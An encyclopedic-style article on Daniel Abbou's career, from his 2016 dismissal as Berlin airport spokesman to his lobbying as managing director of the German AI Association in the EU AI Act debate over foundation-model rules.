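# Daniel Abbou: from press spokesman to managing director of the KI Bundesverband

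## From journalism and government press offices to dismissal by Berlin's airport

Daniel Abbou is a German former journalist and government press spokesman. Since 1 May 2020 he has been managing director of the KI Bundesverband (German AI Association), a trade association of companies that develop artificial intelligence.

Abbou is known outside his profession for two things. In April 2016, the company building Berlin's new airport removed him as its spokesman over a frank magazine interview, about three months after he had started. At the KI Bundesverband, he has spoken for German AI companies against strict rules for foundation models, the large AI models that a developer trains on broad data and that other firms adapt or build into their own products. The rules are part of the AI Act, the EU's regulation on artificial intelligence, which the European Commission proposed in 2021 and the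 EU adopted in 2024.

### Journalist and spokesman

Almost all the information about Abbou's career before 2016 comes from short biographies of the kind written for event speakers. One accompanies *Wird der AI Act zum Innovationsmotor oder zur Innovationsbremse?*, a guest article he wrote for the Deutsche Aktuarvereinigung, the German actuaries' association, in April 2024. Two more are English-language speaker pages from IDS and Rise of AI, both titled *Daniel Abbou*.

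The biographies all give the same outline. Abbou began as a television and radio journalist covering new technologies, then became a press spokesman in several finance and economics ministries. The only minister the biographies name is Ulrich Nußbaum, Berlin's finance senator (the city-state's finance minister) and later a state secretary in the federal economics ministry. Abbou was also deputy government spokesman in the first cabinet of Winfried Kretschmann, the Green politician who became premier of the south-western state of Baden-Württemberg in 2011.

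Abbou was deputy to Rudi Hoogvliet, the state government's spokesman. According to Medientage München's *Rudi Hoogvliet*, Hoogvliet also headed the government's press office and had earlier managed three federal election campaigns for the Greens.

The biographies give no dates for any job Abbou held before 2020, and the terms of the politicians he served give only outer limits. Kretschmann's first cabinet governed from May 2011 to May 2016, and Nußbaum ran Berlin's finances from 2009 to 2014. Abbou must have left Stuttgart by January 2016, when he started at the airport. It is not known whether he worked in Stuttgart or for Nußbaum first, how long he held either post, which other ministries employed him, or which broadcasters he worked for.

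The biographies also don't independently confirm one another. Their wording is so similar, including the sentence about his enthusiasm for digitalisation, that they clearly come from one text, which probably came from Abbou or his office. This is no reason to doubt that he held the posts, because they were public offices and a false claim to one would be easy to expose.

### The airport in early 2016

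When Abbou arrived, the airport company, Flughafen Berlin Brandenburg (FBB), was running its two old airports well but struggling to finish the new one. In FBB's press release *Rekordjahr 2015* (8 January 2016), chief executive Karsten Mühlenfeld called the year's 29.5 million passengers at Schönefeld and Tegel a huge success. Much of the press office's output that spring was similarly positive, announcing new routes to Skopje and Sheffield and a tenth aircraft for easyJet.

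Construction of Berlin's new airport, which Germans know by its code BER, began in 2006, with the opening planned for October 2011. The opening was postponed to June 2012 and then several more times. Knight (2016), in *The never-ending saga*, a report for the broadcaster Deutsche Welle, put the cost at 6.6 billion euros, up from 2.5 billion, and named the smoke-extraction system as the biggest single problem. Taxpayers paid, since the states of Berlin and Brandenburg each owned 37 percent of the airport company and the federal government owned the other 26 percent.

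The terminal could not open without an approved system for extracting smoke in a fire. Flughafen Berlin Brandenburg had redesigned the system and so needed a fifth supplement to the building permit. On 15 February 2016 the company announced that it had submitted the last papers to the local district's building authority. Some of the delay came from the scale of the work. Planners had gone through more than 40,000 documents, covering 63 mechanical extraction systems and 190 smoke-extraction scenarios, and had worked them into an application of nearly 5,000 documents. The largest installation, number 14, had proved hard to control, so engineers were splitting it into several smaller ones.

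The authority was not satisfied. On 11 March management told the company's supervisory board that officials had asked for more. It promised to present a way forward at the next meeting, in April. Earlier in March the newspaper Tagesspiegel had revealed that the permit was still missing.

This mattered because the timetable had almost no slack. Knight reported that the company planned to finish construction in the summer of 2016 and had set aside about 15 months to test the airport's systems before opening. If construction finished at the end of August, testing would last until the end of November 2017. The official target was to open in the second half of 2017, so anyone following the project could work out that a permit delay of a few months was enough to push the opening into 2018.

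Michael Müller, the mayor of Berlin and chair of the supervisory board, recommended Abbou for the job because he wanted a different tone. He was unhappy that the previous spokesman tended to get defensive when journalists asked about the project, according to The Local's *Berlin Airport PR chief fired for calling project 'shit show'*. Abbou started in January.

### The interview with PR Magazin

Three months later, Abbou gave a four-page interview to PR Magazin, a German trade magazine for public relations. The English-language press reported four remarks from it.

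Asked whether people would ever consider the airport a success, Abbou said that the old management had "messed up too much for that" and that too many billions of euros had been wasted. He said it was still possible to "create a sense of transparency". In its earlier public statements, the company had mostly said that everything would be fine, which he called "bullshit" in both Knight's translation and The Local's. He advised admitting when something had gone wrong, because it would come out anyway.

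He was more careful about the opening date than the headlines suggested. He said that journalists would know the date as soon as he did, and that the company's head of technology still firmly believed 2017 was possible. In his most widely repeated remark, he said that no politician, no airport director and, in Knight's version, "no one who isn't dependent on medication" would give firm guarantees for this airport. The Local rendered the last phrase as "no person who is not addicted to pills". *Berlin airport PR man sacked for being too honest*, in the British magazine ShortList, refers instead to addiction to drugs.

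The three versions differ in wording, but they all mean that nobody in their right mind would promise a date. Translation and headlines distorted the other famous phrase more. The Local's headline has Abbou calling the project a "shit show", and ShortList repeated that. In the body of The Local's article, however, the phrase is part of general advice: "Take responsibility when something has been a shit show". Knight translated the same advice as admitting it "when something has screwed up". This evidence suggests that Abbou was swearing about the company's past habit of denial and about mistakes in general, not about the whole airport, although his verdict on its chances of success was about as harsh.

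The targets of the interview matter too. He blamed the old managers for the waste. Mühlenfeld, his own chief, he praised.

### Dismissal and reactions

Mühlenfeld dismissed Abbou on Monday 11 April 2016. Two days earlier, 6,285 people had taken part in the company's annual night run, which started under the roof of the empty terminal and crossed an unused runway.

Mühlenfeld said Abbou had been relieved of his duties because the interview "was not agreed with management". In the remarks that Knight and The Local quoted, he objected only to the procedure and did not dispute what Abbou had said about the money, the earlier statements or the date.

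Müller said the affair was for the airport company alone to deal with. This was a weak answer, since he had recommended Abbou and chaired the company's supervisory board.

Opposition politicians were less restrained. Andreas Otto, a Green who headed the Berlin parliament's committee on the airport, found it "incomprehensible that transparency and openness are being punished" and contrasted Abbou's clear words with years of silence. Axel Vogel, a Green in Brandenburg's parliament, told the regional broadcaster RBB that the age of "walling up" was continuing. He thought Abbou had wrongly assumed that a culture of fear had ended when Mühlenfeld's predecessor, Hartmut Mehdorn, left, and was now being punished for that mistake. Both men had an interest in embarrassing the governments that owned the airport, so their sympathy is weak evidence about who was right. Otto did, however, identify the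 awkward fact that the mayor had wanted a more open spokesman and the company had dismissed Abbou for being open.

### Whether a spokesman may say such things

Mühlenfeld's decision can reasonably be defended. Readers take a press spokesman's claim that billions were wasted as the company's position, whereas they would take the same claim from an engineer as one man's opinion, and a company is entitled to decide its position before it is published. The timing was also poor, because officials were still examining the permit application and the supervisory board was due to hear that month what management would do about it. The Local noted that the two states were also likely to owe millions in compensation to airlines that had planned around the original opening. An airline's lawyer could have used a statement from the company's own press office that its managers had wasted billions. However,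 Mühlenfeld is not on record as giving any of these further reasons, and they may not have influenced him.

In Abbou's defence, very little in the April interview was new except the speaker and his vocabulary. The budget figures and missed dates were already public. Müller himself conceded, in an account that German History in Documents and Images reproduces, that with hindsight it had been "a mistake to dismiss the general planners from the airport". The airport's leaders could evidently be candid about the past. Even the company's finance director, Heike Fölster, had invoked transparency in February when she explained why the company had asked the agency Moody's for a credit rating.

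The remark about guarantees is harder to defend on those grounds because it concerned the current management's own target. Abbou had not said that the 2017 target would be missed, but a company asking its owners, its bank and the airlines to plan for that date would find it hard to tolerate a spokesman who jokes that only someone on medication would guarantee it.

Neither Knight nor The Local reported whether Abbou had previously been free to give interviews without clearing them. If he had standing instructions to ask first, he broke them, and his mandate for openness is no excuse. If he had no such instructions, management applied a rule retroactively, and Otto's word "punished" is about right. Either way, being accurate would not by itself have given Abbou the authority to speak. Mühlenfeld's reason justifies a reprimand, but it is less convincing as the whole reason for removing a man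 after three months, and the content of the interview surely played a part.

### How events turned out

Abbou was right on the substance, as the airport did not open in 2017. The Local's *Berlin's chaos airport sacks boss amid leadership struggle* (2017) reported that by March of that year the company had put off the opening five times and the supervisory board had removed Mühlenfeld as well. Mühlenfeld's removal came eleven months after Abbou's. Engelbert Lütke Daldrup, until then a senior official in Berlin's government, succeeded him. Brandenburg's premier, Dietmar Woidke, declared that there must be no further delays in Staatskanzlei Brandenburg's press release on the change, *Woidke zur Neubesetzung der FBB-Geschäftsführung* (2017).

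The airport received its operating licence in May 2020, the same month Abbou took over the KI Bundesverband. It opened on 31 October 2020, nine years after the first planned date.

His refusal to guarantee anything therefore looks sensible. If he erred, it was by being too optimistic when he passed on the head of technology's belief that 2017 was still possible. He deserves only modest credit for foresight, since newspapers had already reported the missing permit and the 15 months of tests, and many people outside the company had drawn the same conclusion. He also claimed that the truth would come out anyway, which Tagesspiegel had already proved by reporting on the permit.

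His later official biographies do not mention the airport. The 2024 text in the Deutsche Aktuarvereinigung article goes from journalism and the ministries to the KI Bundesverband. The IDS and Rise of AI pages do the same, adding only that he founded a venture named AI Hub Europe and advised politicians and companies before he joined the association. The omission predates the 2024 text, since the Rise of AI page describes Nußbaum as the current state secretary in Berlin, a post the 2024 text treats as past.

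The omission may not mean much. Speakers' biographies run to four or five sentences, few people would use one of them on a job that lasted three months, and the 2024 text also leaves out AI Hub Europe. Still, anyone who relies on these texts will read about the posts in which Abbou spoke for ministers but miss the airport job, in which his own words made international news.

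## Leading the KI Bundesverband: appointment, duties and members

Abbou was appointed at the KI Bundesverband four years after the airport dismissed him. His biographies mention only AI Hub Europe and his advisory work in between, without naming any clients or explaining what AI Hub Europe did. It may have been a substantial business or simply the name under which he consulted.

According to IDS Imaging's *Portrait of Daniel Abbou*, he is responsible for political communication, press relations and support for funding projects. No known source explains why the association chose him in May 2020. It may have been because, as a former spokesman for finance and economics ministries, he would have known how officials handle all three.

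Abbou at first shared the post of managing director with Vanessa Cann. An undated presentation by the KI Bundesverband lists them both in that role, and Cann still had the title in January 2023. By October of that year, the Lobbyregister (2023), the public register of organisations that lobby Germany's parliament and federal government, listed Cann as a board member and Abbou as the only managing director.

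### Board and office

The association's members elect a board to a three-year term at their general meeting. All five current board members also hold senior posts in AI companies. Abbou runs the office as an employee, not an elected official.

Abbou and the board share the association's political work. The association's current register entry, Lobbyregister's *Bundesverband der Unternehmen der Künstlichen Intelligenz in Deutschland e.V* (2026), names Abbou and the five board members as its legal representatives. These six and Alessandro Blank lobby for it directly. Among the board members, Annika von Mutius is responsible for government relations and Robert Kilian for regulation. Kilian also leads the association's working group on policy. Abbou therefore helps present the association's positions but does not set them alone.

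Jörg Bienert, one of the association's founders, chaired it for most of Abbou's time there. Bienert and Rasmus Rothe both kept their seats in the November 2021 board election (KI Bundesverband, 2021). Press releases often quoted Bienert and listed Abbou as the press contact. A statement from the association is therefore weak evidence of Abbou's own views unless it quotes him.

In November 2025 the members elected Rothe as chair. He co-founded Merantix, a Berlin company that sets up AI businesses. According to the KI Bundesverband (2025), the new board serves until 2028 and also includes Andreas Blattmann of Black Forest Labs, which develops its own foundation models, and Philipp Müller of Signatrix, which makes image-recognition software for shops.

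Bienert and Vanessa Just, who had been in charge of finance on the board, moved into the office as deputy managing directors. Abbou's former chair thus became his deputy, at least by title. The KI Bundesverband had already appointed Stefanie Baade as a deputy managing director on 1 January 2024, as it announced in *Stefanie Baade wird stv. Geschäftsführerin* (2024). She had run its work in Baden-Württemberg and its project at IPAI, an AI innovation park in Heilbronn. It is unclear whether she kept the post after the reshuffle.

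Abbou stayed where he was. He was still managing director on 29 June 2026, when the association renewed its register entry.

### Who the members are

The association calls itself Germany's largest AI network and reports its membership in press releases. The KI Bundesverband (2023) claimed more than 400 AI companies as members in January 2023. It reported just under 400 that August and about 400 in January 2024. The count then rose to more than 590 in November 2025 and more than 650 in June 2026, so nearly all the recorded growth under Abbou came after the start of 2024.

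These numbers are slightly too high. The association told the lobby register that it had 635 members on 31 May 2026, but 66 of them were individuals, which leaves 569 organisations. The fifteen new corporate members announced two weeks later would bring that to at most 584 if nobody else joined in the meantime. But the same announcement describes the network as "more than 650 companies".

The new corporate members joined because of a change in the association's statutes. Membership had been for companies that develop AI, but in November 2025 the general meeting opened it to companies in other industries that employ their own AI teams. These companies must have a separate AI department with at least ten full-time staff, according to the KI Bundesverband's *Nach Satzungsreform* (2026). Among the first to join were the engine maker DEUTZ, the coffee and retail company Tchibo and the IT services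 company CANCOM. Others, such as Exasol and Adito Software, are software companies.

In the lobby register, the association still argues on behalf of German AI companies, many of them start-ups and small and medium-sized enterprises (SMEs). In EU usage, an SME has fewer than 250 staff and limited turnover or assets. This description probably fits most of the members, but not DEUTZ or Tchibo, which employ thousands of people and use AI to run another business. The threshold of ten staff keeps out companies that merely buy AI products, but an engine maker's interests still differ from a start-up's, and the two may disagree on regulation.

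### Money from members and from the state

The association has a small budget. In 2025 its members paid between €180,001 and €190,000 in fees, or roughly €300 each. It spent between €70,001 and €80,000 on lobbying and counted the equivalent of one full-time employee working on it. It reported no donations and no public grants above €10,000.

Those figures leave out the Akademie für Künstliche Intelligenz (AKI), a non-profit company that the association owns outright. Abbou and Valentina Kerst are its joint managing directors. AKI has the same Berlin address as the association and a separate entry in the register, Lobbyregister's *Akademie für künstliche Intelligenz AKI gGmbH* (2026). AKI's official purpose is to promote science and research, but it also lobbies for the association, which pays it nothing for this work.

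Most of the public money goes to AKI. In 2025 it received six public grants worth between €1.60 million and €1.66 million in total. The largest, just under €1 million, came from a federal programme for coal-mining regions and supported AI Village, a project to build an AI innovation campus. Another federal grant of almost €200,000 paid for a network that helps smaller businesses in Franconia go digital. The European Commission supported three projects, two of them on large language models. AKI also received between €180,001 and €190,000 from Die KI Stiftung, a foundation in Heilbronn.

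AKI had large companies among its paying members before the association changed its statutes. It collected between €150,001 and €160,000 in fees in 2025, and the biggest contributors were REWE Digital, the logistics company Kühne & Nagel and the farm-machinery maker Claas. Large companies were thus already helping to fund Abbou's operation by a different route, so the admission of DEUTZ and Tchibo in 2026 was less of a change than the press release suggested.

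AKI reported lobbying expenses of €70,001 to €80,000 for 2025, the same range as the association, and it also reported one full-time employee. For 2024 it had declared €60,001 to €70,000, according to the Lobbyregister (2025). It is unclear from the entries whether the two organisations counted the same work twice, so their combined spending in 2025 could have been anywhere between €70,001 and €160,000.

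Public grants to AKI were between eight and ten times the fees that the association collected. The grants funded specific projects, and neither organisation could simply spend them on lobbying. Even so, Abbou manages two bodies that benefit when governments spend more on AI, which is relevant when the association asks for such spending.

### LEAM and the case for public investment

The association's most ambitious request was LEAM, short for Large European AI Models. Bienert, who started the initiative, presented it on 30 June 2021, a year after the American company OpenAI released its language model GPT-3. According to the KI Bundesverband (2021), he feared that American and Chinese models would soon replace other kinds of AI and leave European companies dependent on them. The initiative aimed to build large models in Europe, with European training data and computing capacity, and to let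 anyone use them free of charge.

An early concept paper estimated that a computing centre for this purpose would cost about €300 million to build and €20 million a year to run. The federal economics ministry then commissioned a feasibility study, which the KI Bundesverband published in January 2023 as *Große KI-Modelle für Deutschland*.

The study covered 125 foundation models released worldwide since 2017. Of these, 73 percent came from the United States and 15 percent from China, which leaves about 15 models for all other countries. Companies had developed 86 percent and academic institutions 13 percent. The only German model in the study's charts of training effort was Luminous, from the Heidelberg company Aleph Alpha.

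These percentages are based on the number of models, regardless of quality or use. They show where models were being developed, but are a poor measure of how dependent German companies were. The study argued separately for that dependence, finding that the leading models covered German and most other European languages less well than English, that their licences restricted commercial use, and that customers could not be sure of permanent access to a model they had adapted.

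The study also explained why Germany's existing supercomputers were not enough. Researchers could book time on them to train a known type of model, but developing new types takes many experiments, which require continuous access to large machines. According to the study, copying existing models would become easier as computing power grew, while the power needed for the next generation would rise sharply. This strengthens the case for a dedicated centre, but its main weakness is that a single investment of €300 million would not keep Germany competitive for long if the requirements kept rising.

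The study was not independent of the plan it assessed. The association managed the project, and its partners included research institutes and companies that could expect to work with the new centre, among them Merantix Momentum, part of Rothe's group. They had expertise, but also an interest in finding the project feasible.

Abbou had little visible part in this. He was the press contact when Bienert presented LEAM, and the study credits him as one of ten staff members who helped with it and with a LEAM conference.

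### What became of the plan

In March 2023 the federal government answered questions from the parliamentary group of the AfD, a right-wing opposition party, in *Initiative LEAM des Bundesverbandes Künstliche Intelligenz*. It considered the figure of €300 million plausible and said that it was examining the study's options, including the use of existing computing centres, but it promised no money.

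The government also rejected the association's central warning that a lack of suitable computing capacity acutely endangered Europe's digital sovereignty, meaning its ability to act independently in digital technology. It replied that Germany and Europe were consistently advancing the key technologies. The government conceded that non-European suppliers dominated the market for foundation models, but it had no figures on how much German companies used American ones.

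By August 2023 the KI Bundesverband (2023) was complaining that the government had spent only €1.28 billion of its AI strategy budget by May, although it had raised that budget to €5 billion in 2020, and that the draft budget for 2024 contained clear cuts. Bienert again called for more supercomputing capacity. The association was evidently willing to criticise the ministries that awarded it public grants. When the governing coalition broke up in November 2024, the KI Bundesverband (2024) again asked for more support for key technologies.

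Abbou also made the argument about independence in his own name. In December 2024 *Lust am Aufbruch* (2024), the magazine of the Heilbronn innovation park IPAI, published "Europa muss unabhängiger werden" ("Europe must become more independent"), a dialogue between him and Andreas Liebl, chief executive of appliedAI, which helps businesses adopt AI. The magazine was a friendly place for the discussion, since the association had its own project at IPAI.

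Abbou made his clearest statement on the subject in April 2025, after three parties had agreed on a programme for the next federal government. They had promised to make Germany a leading AI nation, and he said the association would judge the government by that promise. The KI Bundesverband (2025) quoted him as saying that the geopolitical situation called for "a determined strengthening of the digital sovereignty of Germany and Europe". He named no sum or project, which made the demand much vaguer than LEAM, although a short reaction to a coalition agreement would not normally include a budget.

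In November 2025 the association did get a publicly funded model project. The KI Bundesverband's *Rückenwind für die KI-Entwicklung in Deutschland und Europa* (2025) announced SOOFI (Sovereign Open Source Foundation Models), for which the economics ministry was providing €20 million until the end of July 2026. The association leads the consortium, with Bienert in charge. Several organisations that worked on the LEAM study are taking part, including Merantix Momentum and the Fraunhofer institute IAIS. The consortium aims to build an open language model with 100 billion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training, and to develop a second model from it for multi-step reasoning.

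The announcement does not mention LEAM, but SOOFI's aims are largely the same. Its budget is a fifteenth of what LEAM's computing centre would have cost, and the consortium trains its models in a Deutsche Telekom data centre instead of building its own. In 2026 it announced Soofi S, its first model. According to Fraunhofer IIS's *Soofi announces model for industrial AI in Europe*, Bienert, by then managing director of the association's Center for Sovereign AI, presented it as a way for businesses to avoid permanent dependence on individual non-European models.

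LEAM led to no known dedicated computing centre, but its idea of open European models survived in a smaller project, SOOFI. AKI helps to manage SOOFI and handles its publicity. The project brought AKI between €70,001 and €80,000 in 2025.

### The European AI Forum

Abbou has also been president of the European AI Forum, a network of national AI associations that began to take shape through joint conferences. Associations from Germany, France, Austria, Croatia, Slovenia, Bulgaria, the Netherlands and Poland organised the third conference in June 2021, and Bienert presented LEAM there.

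It is not known when Abbou became president of the forum or whhe​ther he still holds the post. Green Transition's *Даниел Абу*, a Bulgarian speaker page, mentions the title but gives no dates. The KI Bundesverband still belonged to the forum in June 2026, but its register entry does not name the forum's officers.

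## The dispute over foundation-model rules in the AI Act

The Commission's 2021 proposal for the AI Act sorted AI systems by use. It would ban a few uses, place heavy duties on high-risk ones such as hiring or critical infrastructure, and leave most others largely alone. The proposal had no articles on foundation models, which fit this scheme badly because they have no single use. The same language model can run in a video game and in software that ranks job applicants.

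After OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, legislators had to decide whether the law should bind the developers of foundation models or only the companies that put them to risky uses. Either choice was difficult because deployers, the companies that build someone else's model into their own products, cannot see how it was trained, and developers cannot foresee everything their customers will do. The KI Bundesverband had both developers and deployers as members.

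### Abbou's objection to Parliament's text

The European Parliament adopted its position on 14 June 2023. Its Article 28b would have required developers of foundation models to meet rules on data governance, performance, energy use and technical documentation, regardless of how their customers used the models.

Abbou objected the same day in a press release from the KI Bundesverband (2023). He said that the rules would bring "dangerously high compliance costs" and considerable liability risks for European AI companies. He added that European foundation models would be in acute danger and that only large US technology companies would benefit.

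The argument is plausible because much of the cost of compliance is fixed. American companies selling in Europe must follow the same rules, but a developer with 60 employees has to document and test a model about as thoroughly as one with 60,000, so compliance takes a larger share of its budget. But Abbou gave no figures, and he apparently did not know the cost himself. A few weeks later the association complained that the Commission's impact assessment had not covered foundation models, so legislators did not know what the rules would cost.

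As an alternative, the association proposed a general duty to label content made by generative AI. Labelling could not replace Article 28b, because people could use a label to identify where a text or picture came from, but deployers still wouldn't know what data a model was trained on or how often it fails. The final AI Act contains both labelling rules and duties on model developers.

That June, Abbou also signed an open letter to the EU institutions, *Offener Brief an die Vertreter der Europäischen Kommission*. About 160 people signed, most of them executives, including the heads of Siemens, Renault and Deutsche Telekom and the three founders of Mistral, a French developer of language models. Bienert and Rothe signed too.

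The signatories' complaint about disproportionate compliance costs and liability risks closely matches Abbou's statement of 14 June. They also predicted that innovative companies would move abroad and that investors would pull out of European foundation models. They wanted the law to set only general principles, which a specialised EU expert body would apply and adjust as the technology changed. They accepted the need to examine transparency in development, labels for AI-generated content and safety tests before release, but objected to fixing detailed duties in a statute while the real risks were so unclear.

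Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at the American company Meta, was another signatory. His signature counts against Abbou's claim that only the large American companies stood to gain from strict rules, although LeCun may have signed for reasons other than Meta's commercial interest.

### Developers and deployers within the association

In July the German AI Association set out its position at length in *Towards the finish line* (2023), which Abbou wrote with ten others. They called Parliament's requirements largely unworkable but listed duties they would accept for developers: reasonable transparency and data governance, documentation that authorities could demand, documented cybersecurity tests, and standard tests of a model's behaviour, supervised by a certification authority.

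Comments from companies in the paper show how far the members' interests diverged. Jonas Andrulis, founder and chief executive of Aleph Alpha, objected that Article 28b shifted responsibility onto developers. He said they could not reduce a model's risks or assess bias in its data without knowing how customers intended to use the model.

Sina Youn spoke for a deployer, super.AI, which extracts information from documents and images, partly with OpenAI's GPT-4. The company could only hope that OpenAI would comply with the law on time. Youn asked whether super.AI could keep using a model if it suspected that the developer had broken the rules, and who would then be liable.

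### The three governments' plan

By autumn 2023 the AI Act was in trilogue, the negotiation between Parliament, Council and Commission on the final text. Spain, which held the Council presidency, proposed tiered rules, with stricter duties for the most powerful models. On 9 November Germany, France and Italy turned against any such rules at a meeting of a Council working group. Parliament's representatives reportedly ended the meeting two hours early, according to *AI Act at risk* (2023) by the law firm Taylor Wessing. The firm attributed the three countries' change of position to pressure from national AI companies, particularly Aleph Alpha and Mistral.

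On 18 November, France, Germany and Italy circulated their own plan, *An innovation-friendly approach based on European values for the AI Act* (2023), which proposed "mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct". Each developer would have to provide a model card, a technical description with details such as the model's size, intended use, known limits, and the results of bias studies and security tests. A new governance body could check the cards. There would be no sanctions at first, but if developers repeatedly broke the code and failed to correct the breaches, the EU could create a system of sanctions after an observation period and a further impact assessment.

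### The association's statement of 30 November

The association replied under its English name, the German AI Association (2023), without naming a speaker. It agreed with the three governments that the law should concentrate on high-risk applications. It rejected ranking models by the number of computing operations used to train them (FLOPs), which it considered impractical and inflexible. It also wanted to protect developers' trade secrets and saw no need for new copyright provisions, since an EU directive already covered the subject.

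Deployers outnumber developers, the association wrote, and many are SMEs with few resources for compliance. It argued that without adequate documentation of what a model can do, deployers would have to pay for their own costly safeguards and would still face unmanageable liability. Some would give up on the technology, and European developers would lose customers. Others would turn to developers rich enough to cover their customers' legal claims, further strengthening the largest companies.

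In June Abbou had argued that rules for developers would create liability risks and help the American giants. The association now argued that a lack of documentation from developers could also create liability risks and entrench the largest companies. The two claims are compatible, because heavy duties can seriously harm small developers and missing information can do the same to small deployers. But once the association accepted both, it could no longer argue that every duty on developers helps the American giants, and the dispute became one about which duties to impose.

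The association called for a "clearly specified and defined list of minimum requirements" for an equally well-defined set of developers. It supported the spirit of the Commission's latest compromise, which, according to Fortune (2023), would require makers of particularly powerful models to document them and accept official monitoring. Its position was somewhere between those of the governments and Parliament.

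The statement was vague on the points that most needed precision. It omitted the list, although the July paper had included a draft, and did not specify which developers should be covered. The association had rejected computing power as the criterion without proposing another.

### An example: a small firm's hiring tool

Suppose a firm with 20 employees uses a larger company's language model to build a tool that ranks job applicants. Hiring is a high-risk use under the AI Act, so the firm must manage the tool's risks, document how it works, show that it is accurate and make human oversight possible. The firm has these duties as the tool's "provider", while the Act calls the employer who uses the tool the "deployer". The Commission later proposed to delay these duties.

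The firm needs to know whether the model ranks women or older people below equally qualified applicants. It can test this by submitting pairs of CVs that differ only in name or age. But it can't inspect the training data or find out which biases the developer has discovered, and it must repeat its tests whenever the developer changes the model. If a rejected applicant sues, the firm has to answer for the model's behaviour without being able to fully explain it.

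Under the three governments' plan, the firm would have received a model card. If the card contained little about bias, the firm could have reported the developer, but no authority could initially have penalized it. Under the association's plan, the developer would have had to give the firm a fixed set of information from the start.

Andrulis's objection is weak against a duty of that kind, because a developer can disclose what data it used and which tests it ran without foreseeing that someone will build a hiring tool on its model. The objection is much stronger against a duty to prevent harm in every later use.

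The association also wanted to ease the firm's burden by narrowing the high-risk category. The July paper called it excessive to classify all AI for employment as high-risk. If legislators had agreed, some makers of hiring tools would have avoided the paperwork, and applicants screened with those tools would have lost the protection that comes with it.

### The critics and how far they were right

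Jascha Bareis argued against the governments' plan in Verfassungsblog's *BigTech’s Efforts to Derail the AI Act* (2023). Bareis wrote that self-regulation meant lofty principles, with no outside check on whether companies followed them and no sanctions if they didn't, and that it would shift compliance and liability costs from the biggest AI companies to thousands of smaller businesses and public agencies. The article quoted a letter of 28 November in which AI experts warned the German government that an AI Act without foundation models would count as "a historic failure".

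The critics had support from business and government. AI4People's *The AI Act and the defense of the public good* (2023), an open letter of 26 November, noted that the European Digital SME Alliance, with 45,000 business members, also wanted rules for foundation models. Germany's data protection authorities opposed self-regulation as well, according to Table.Media's *AI Act* (2023).

Bareis overstated the first point. The three governments had provided for a body that could check model cards, and they had left room for sanctions later. These safeguards were weak, however, because the checks were optional and a developer could have ignored the code for a long time before anyone could punish it.

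Bareis also classed Aleph Alpha and Mistral as "BigTech", alongside Meta and Alphabet, Google's parent company. Aleph Alpha had around 60 employees at the time and sold less than €1 million worth of products and services in 2023, according to *This German startup is Europe’s best hope for developing AI advancement* (Bergen, 2024). Rules with little effect on Alphabet could have hurt a company of that size.

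The critics were right about the shift of costs to smaller businesses. The association had made much the same point five days before Bareis did, and its agreement is some evidence for the criticism because it also represented developers who wanted lighter rules.

### From the December deal to adoption

The negotiators reached a deal in December 2023. All developers of general-purpose AI models, the Act's term for foundation models, must meet transparency rules. Developers of models with "systemic risk" must also evaluate them, assess their risks, test them against attacks and report incidents. The deal included both the binding rules and the tiers that the three governments had opposed.

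Philipp Hacker, a law professor who had signed the June letter and co-written the July paper, told journalists that he was personally pleased with the emerging compromise (Science Media Center, *Transkript AI Act SMC Press Briefing*, 2023).

The association also welcomed the deal, mainly for the legal certainty it promised. The KI Bundesverband's *EU AI Act* (2023) quoted Kilian, who wanted the burden divided fairly between developers and deployers, and Bienert, who doubted that the Act did enough for innovation. It did not quote Abbou.

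In January 2024 it became uncertain whether the German government would approve the text. The KI Bundesverband (2024) warned, again without naming a speaker, that the law's failure might do more damage than the law itself. With European elections approaching, a delay could leave businesses unsure for months whether to introduce AI products. The association still wanted quick corrections, especially to the definition of AI.

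In his April guest article for the Deutsche Aktuarvereinigung, Abbou called the Act a compromise with elements "we can live with". But he found the sections on high-risk uses and general-purpose AI disproportionate, and thought parts of the Act had become blanket regulation of a technology. He wanted the three years of work on rules to be followed by an equal effort to fund European AI, which he compared to the shift in German defence policy in 2022.

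He also urged the EU to avoid "unrealistic doomsday scenarios", but accepted that Europe needs workable AI regulation that reduces real risks and threats. He did not say which scenarios he meant or why they were unrealistic. Bienert had used nearly the same words in his foreword to the July 2023 paper, so Abbou was probably repeating the association's established line.

Some leading developers take such dangers more seriously. Kaplan (2026), chief science officer of the American developer Anthropic, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that uncertainty about alignment (making AI systems do what people intend) was a reason to prevent AI from improving itself without human oversight. Abbou's dismissal therefore needed an argument, although Kaplan's view doesn't prove that a catastrophe is likely.

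By then he had turned much of his attention to enforcement. In the April article he recalled how differently EU countries had applied the General Data Protection Regulation, the EU's privacy law, and warned against strict enforcement in Germany alongside laxer standards elsewhere. When the Council adopted the AI Act on 21 May 2024, he said that harmonised implementation would determine whether it succeeded, according to the KI Bundesverband's *Annahme des AI Acts durch den Rat der Europäischen Union* (2024). His point applied mainly to the high-risk rules, because the Commission's AI Office supervises general-purpose models for the whole EU.

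### Abbou's forecast against later events

Since August 2025, developers of general-purpose models have had to document their models, provide information to the companies that build on them, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data. They have until August 2027 to make older models comply.

At the end of August 2024, Aleph Alpha stopped competing to build the best models and concentrated on software that helps customers use any developer's models. Regulation was probably not the decisive reason, though the change might look like the harm Abbou had predicted. The duties would not apply for another year, and Andrulis gave other reasons. He told Bergen that a few large companies had come to dominate the field and that computing had become too expensive. "Just having an European LLM is not sufficient as a business model," he said. People close to the company also blamed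 slow decisions. Andrulis had complained loudly about Article 28b in 2023, so he would have had good reason to mention regulation if it had been decisive.

The company did not abandon models altogether. In September 2026 it agreed to merge with the Canadian developer Cohere, with headquarters in Toronto and Berlin (Soltys, *Cohere reaches terms with German peer Aleph Alpha*, 2026). Soon afterwards it released Kolibri, a new language model for public administration and industry (dpa-AFX, *Aleph Alpha*, 2026).

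Other European developers have grown quickly. Mistral raised €3 billion in September 2026 at a valuation of more than €21 billion, according to its announcement, *Making sovereign, open-weight AI the technology frontier*. Black Forest Labs, whose co-founder Blattmann sits on the KI Bundesverband's board, launched publicly in August 2024, the month the AI Act entered into force. It has since raised more than $450 million, according to movetheneedle.news' *Black Forest Labs widens access to AI image generation* (2026), and it released another image model in December 2026. Its presence in San Francisco as well as Freiburg offers some support for the fear that companies would move activities abroad, but access to American investors and staff would explain a Californian office equally well.

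Investors clearly kept funding European foundation models. This counts against the open letter's prediction and Abbou's, but less than it appears, because both concerned Parliament's June 2023 text and the EU adopted a milder one. These figures also omit any companies that the rules discouraged from starting.

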